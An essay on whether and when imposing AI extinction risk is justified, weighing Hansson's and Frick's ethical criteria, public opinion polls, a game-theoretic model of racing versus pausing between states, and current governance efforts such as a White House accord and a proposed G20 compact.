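Suppose a model would let doctors give 100 million patients ten more years of life each, but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. If people have 40 years left on average, that risk would shorten life expectancy by an average of about two weeks per person.

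The release easily passes a test of total expected welfare. The patients gain about a billion years, while the expected loss across eight billion people is 320 million years. If future generations count as well, it probably fails. Only the total matters in this test, even though 7.9 billion people bear the risk and get nothing.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it should make a difference. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and argues that others may override it only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. The medical release might meet it too if healthy people could count on the same treatment when they fell ill, but not if the treatment went only to those who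 could pay a high price.

AI fits Hansson's rule less well than driving does, because the risk is mostly one-way. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the staff of an AI company in San Francisco. To meet the rule, the company's work would have to benefit her in some other way, such as through cheap medicine or a share of the income. She would need to receive that benefit in advance, because nobody can compensate her after extinction.

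According to contractualism, a theory associated with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a small benefit to millions can't outweigh a terrible loss to one person. If the objections are about how things finally turn out, this seems to forbid flying, because somebody will eventually die in a crash and no passenger's convenience compares with that.

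Johann Frick avoids this result in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by looking at each person's prospects beforehand. He imagines a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks it can be justified to every child because each has better prospects with it.

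The medical release also passes under Frick's version of contractualism, which may surprise anyone who expects the theory to work as a veto. A healthy person would lose two weeks of expected life if the release went ahead, while a patient would lose ten years if it didn't. A claim not to be endangered does seem stronger than a claim to be rescued, but it would have to be about 250 times as strong to reverse the result. A safer way of finding the same treatment would do more to weaken the patient's objection, since the patient could then object only to the delay.

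The risk is harder to justify when the benefits are spread thinly, and much of what AI companies sell looks more like this than like a cure. Suppose the release instead gives seven billion people something worth 20 days of life each, perhaps through cheaper software and entertainment, while a billion people without access get nothing. The total is still positive, but the people left out lose about 15 days each, and those who benefit gain only about five each after subtracting their own risk. The people left out now have the strongest objection, so the release fails Frick's test, and it fails Hansson's unless someone finds a way to include them.

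Like Jones's model, Frick's test fails to distinguish a chance that everyone dies together from the same expected number of separate deaths. Frick has argued elsewhere that humanity's survival matters for its own sake, so he wouldn't use this test alone.

### What people say when asked

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 US adults from September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in the US, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting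 innovation. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) adds that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The results of polls on whether AI is worth its risks depend a good deal on the answers offered. In May, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks". Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. The Lowy Institute gave Australians only two answers, that AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks or the reverse. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 34% chose the benefits and 64% the risks. Australians may be more worried, but many of Verasight's undecided Americans might also have chosen the risks if forced to pick.

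In a poll from September 13–15, Politico came closer to asking people whether they would accept a danger. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Some 43% of Americans would let the US fall behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would accept risk to keep the lead. Separately, 48% favoured pausing development of more advanced systems and 31% favoured continuing it.

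None of these polls gave people a probability, so they can't show whether the public would accept the cutoffs in the economic models. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would take a 1% chance of human extinction in exchange for cures for most cancers, then repeating the question with 0.1% and 10%.

It is also unclear how seriously people mean their answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps the others who expect extinction feel they can do nothing about it, or said "likely" without much thought. In either case, voters who rank other issues higher haven't thereby agreed to the risk.

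When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than any other hope. But only 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions about developing and using AI, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

The people building the systems also expect much more from them than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August. The summary also reports that when the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1%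 for the staff and 5.4% for the public.

The survey measured expectations, not willingness to take risks, but the two are connected. Jones, one of its authors, has a rule for when to switch on a dangerous AI. If all the expected growth came from AI, the typical member of staff could accept a yearly extinction risk of about 2.9% under this rule, and the typical adult 0.9%. The staff would accept three times the danger even if both groups valued their lives equally and agreed about how dangerous AI is. Insiders have predicted AI progress better than the public has, so the staff may be right about the growth and their forecasts are worth listening to, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone else.

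### When would a country choose to stop?

If the public refused the risk, governments would still need to act on that refusal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that stopping can be in a country's own interest, against the usual objection that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't.

In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. C is therefore the harm from losing control, measured relative to the value of a safe win. The chance of losing control is 15% for a state that wins by racing and zero for one that wins after pausing.

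Who wins also depends on the leader's head start, Δ, and the uncertainty about the technology, σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the states are equal and rises with the lead. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ = 0.1.

Suppose the states are equal, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins 82% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That falls below 0.5 once C is more than about 1.6, and each state will then keep to a pause as long as the other does. If the rival is racing, however, a state does better by racing too unless C is above 8.9.

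The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for equal states:

| Assumptions | Each pauses if the other pauses, when C is above | Each pauses even if the other races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 50% risk instead of 15% | 0 | 73 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Above the second, both pause whatever the other does. Between the two is what Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust", where each state wants to pause only if it can rely on the other to do the same, so inspections and treaties could decide the outcome. The less intuitive result in the last row follows from the model's assumption that states move faster by cutting more corners. Very dangerous racing therefore makes a joint pause more attractive and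 pausing alone much less attractive.

When the lead is long, the problem is instead that the laggard keeps racing when the leader would pause. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4. The laggard won't pause until C is above about 3.6, because racing is its only real chance of winning.

Jones's single gamble gives a rough estimate of C, assuming that losing the race safely leaves a country about as well off as it is today. With γ = 2 and AI that brings only 10% growth, the loss from extinction would be about 20 times the gain from success, so two equal states should both pause without needing to trust each other. If AI also halves mortality, the ratio falls to about 2.4 and they need a treaty, so greater medical benefits make the race harder to stop.

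The model makes pausing look better than it is. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and the superintelligence it builds is perfectly safe. Two states that both pause therefore get the benefits without the risk, which makes the "moratorium" closer to careful development than to a ban. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps for decades, and some risk would remain when it ended.

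Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real races involve many moves and possibly more than two countries, and extra competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. The loser might later build its own superintelligence. Politicians worry about the next election as well as the national interest. The 15% risk is an assumption drawn from expert surveys that disagree widely.

Governments' actions depend on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's order on AI safety the same year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Ortutay and Sanders report that he has resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage. Public alarm has grown faster than government caution,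 and in this model only governments can pause AI development.

### Who decides now

For now, the companies decide, with some supervision from the US government. On September 29, 2026, leading developers and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may catch carelessness that a company would miss or hide, but the accord is voluntary, and the US government is accountable only to Americans, who are about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

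Britain has proposed something broader. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20's members now include the African Union and represent well over two-thirds of the world's people, so a compact among them would be a much better substitute for consent than an agreement between one president and six companies. But G20 agreements rarely bind anyone, and none of the four subjects is a limit on how much risk a developer may impose. To meet Hansson's condition, the compact would also have to promise countries that build no AI a share of what it produces.
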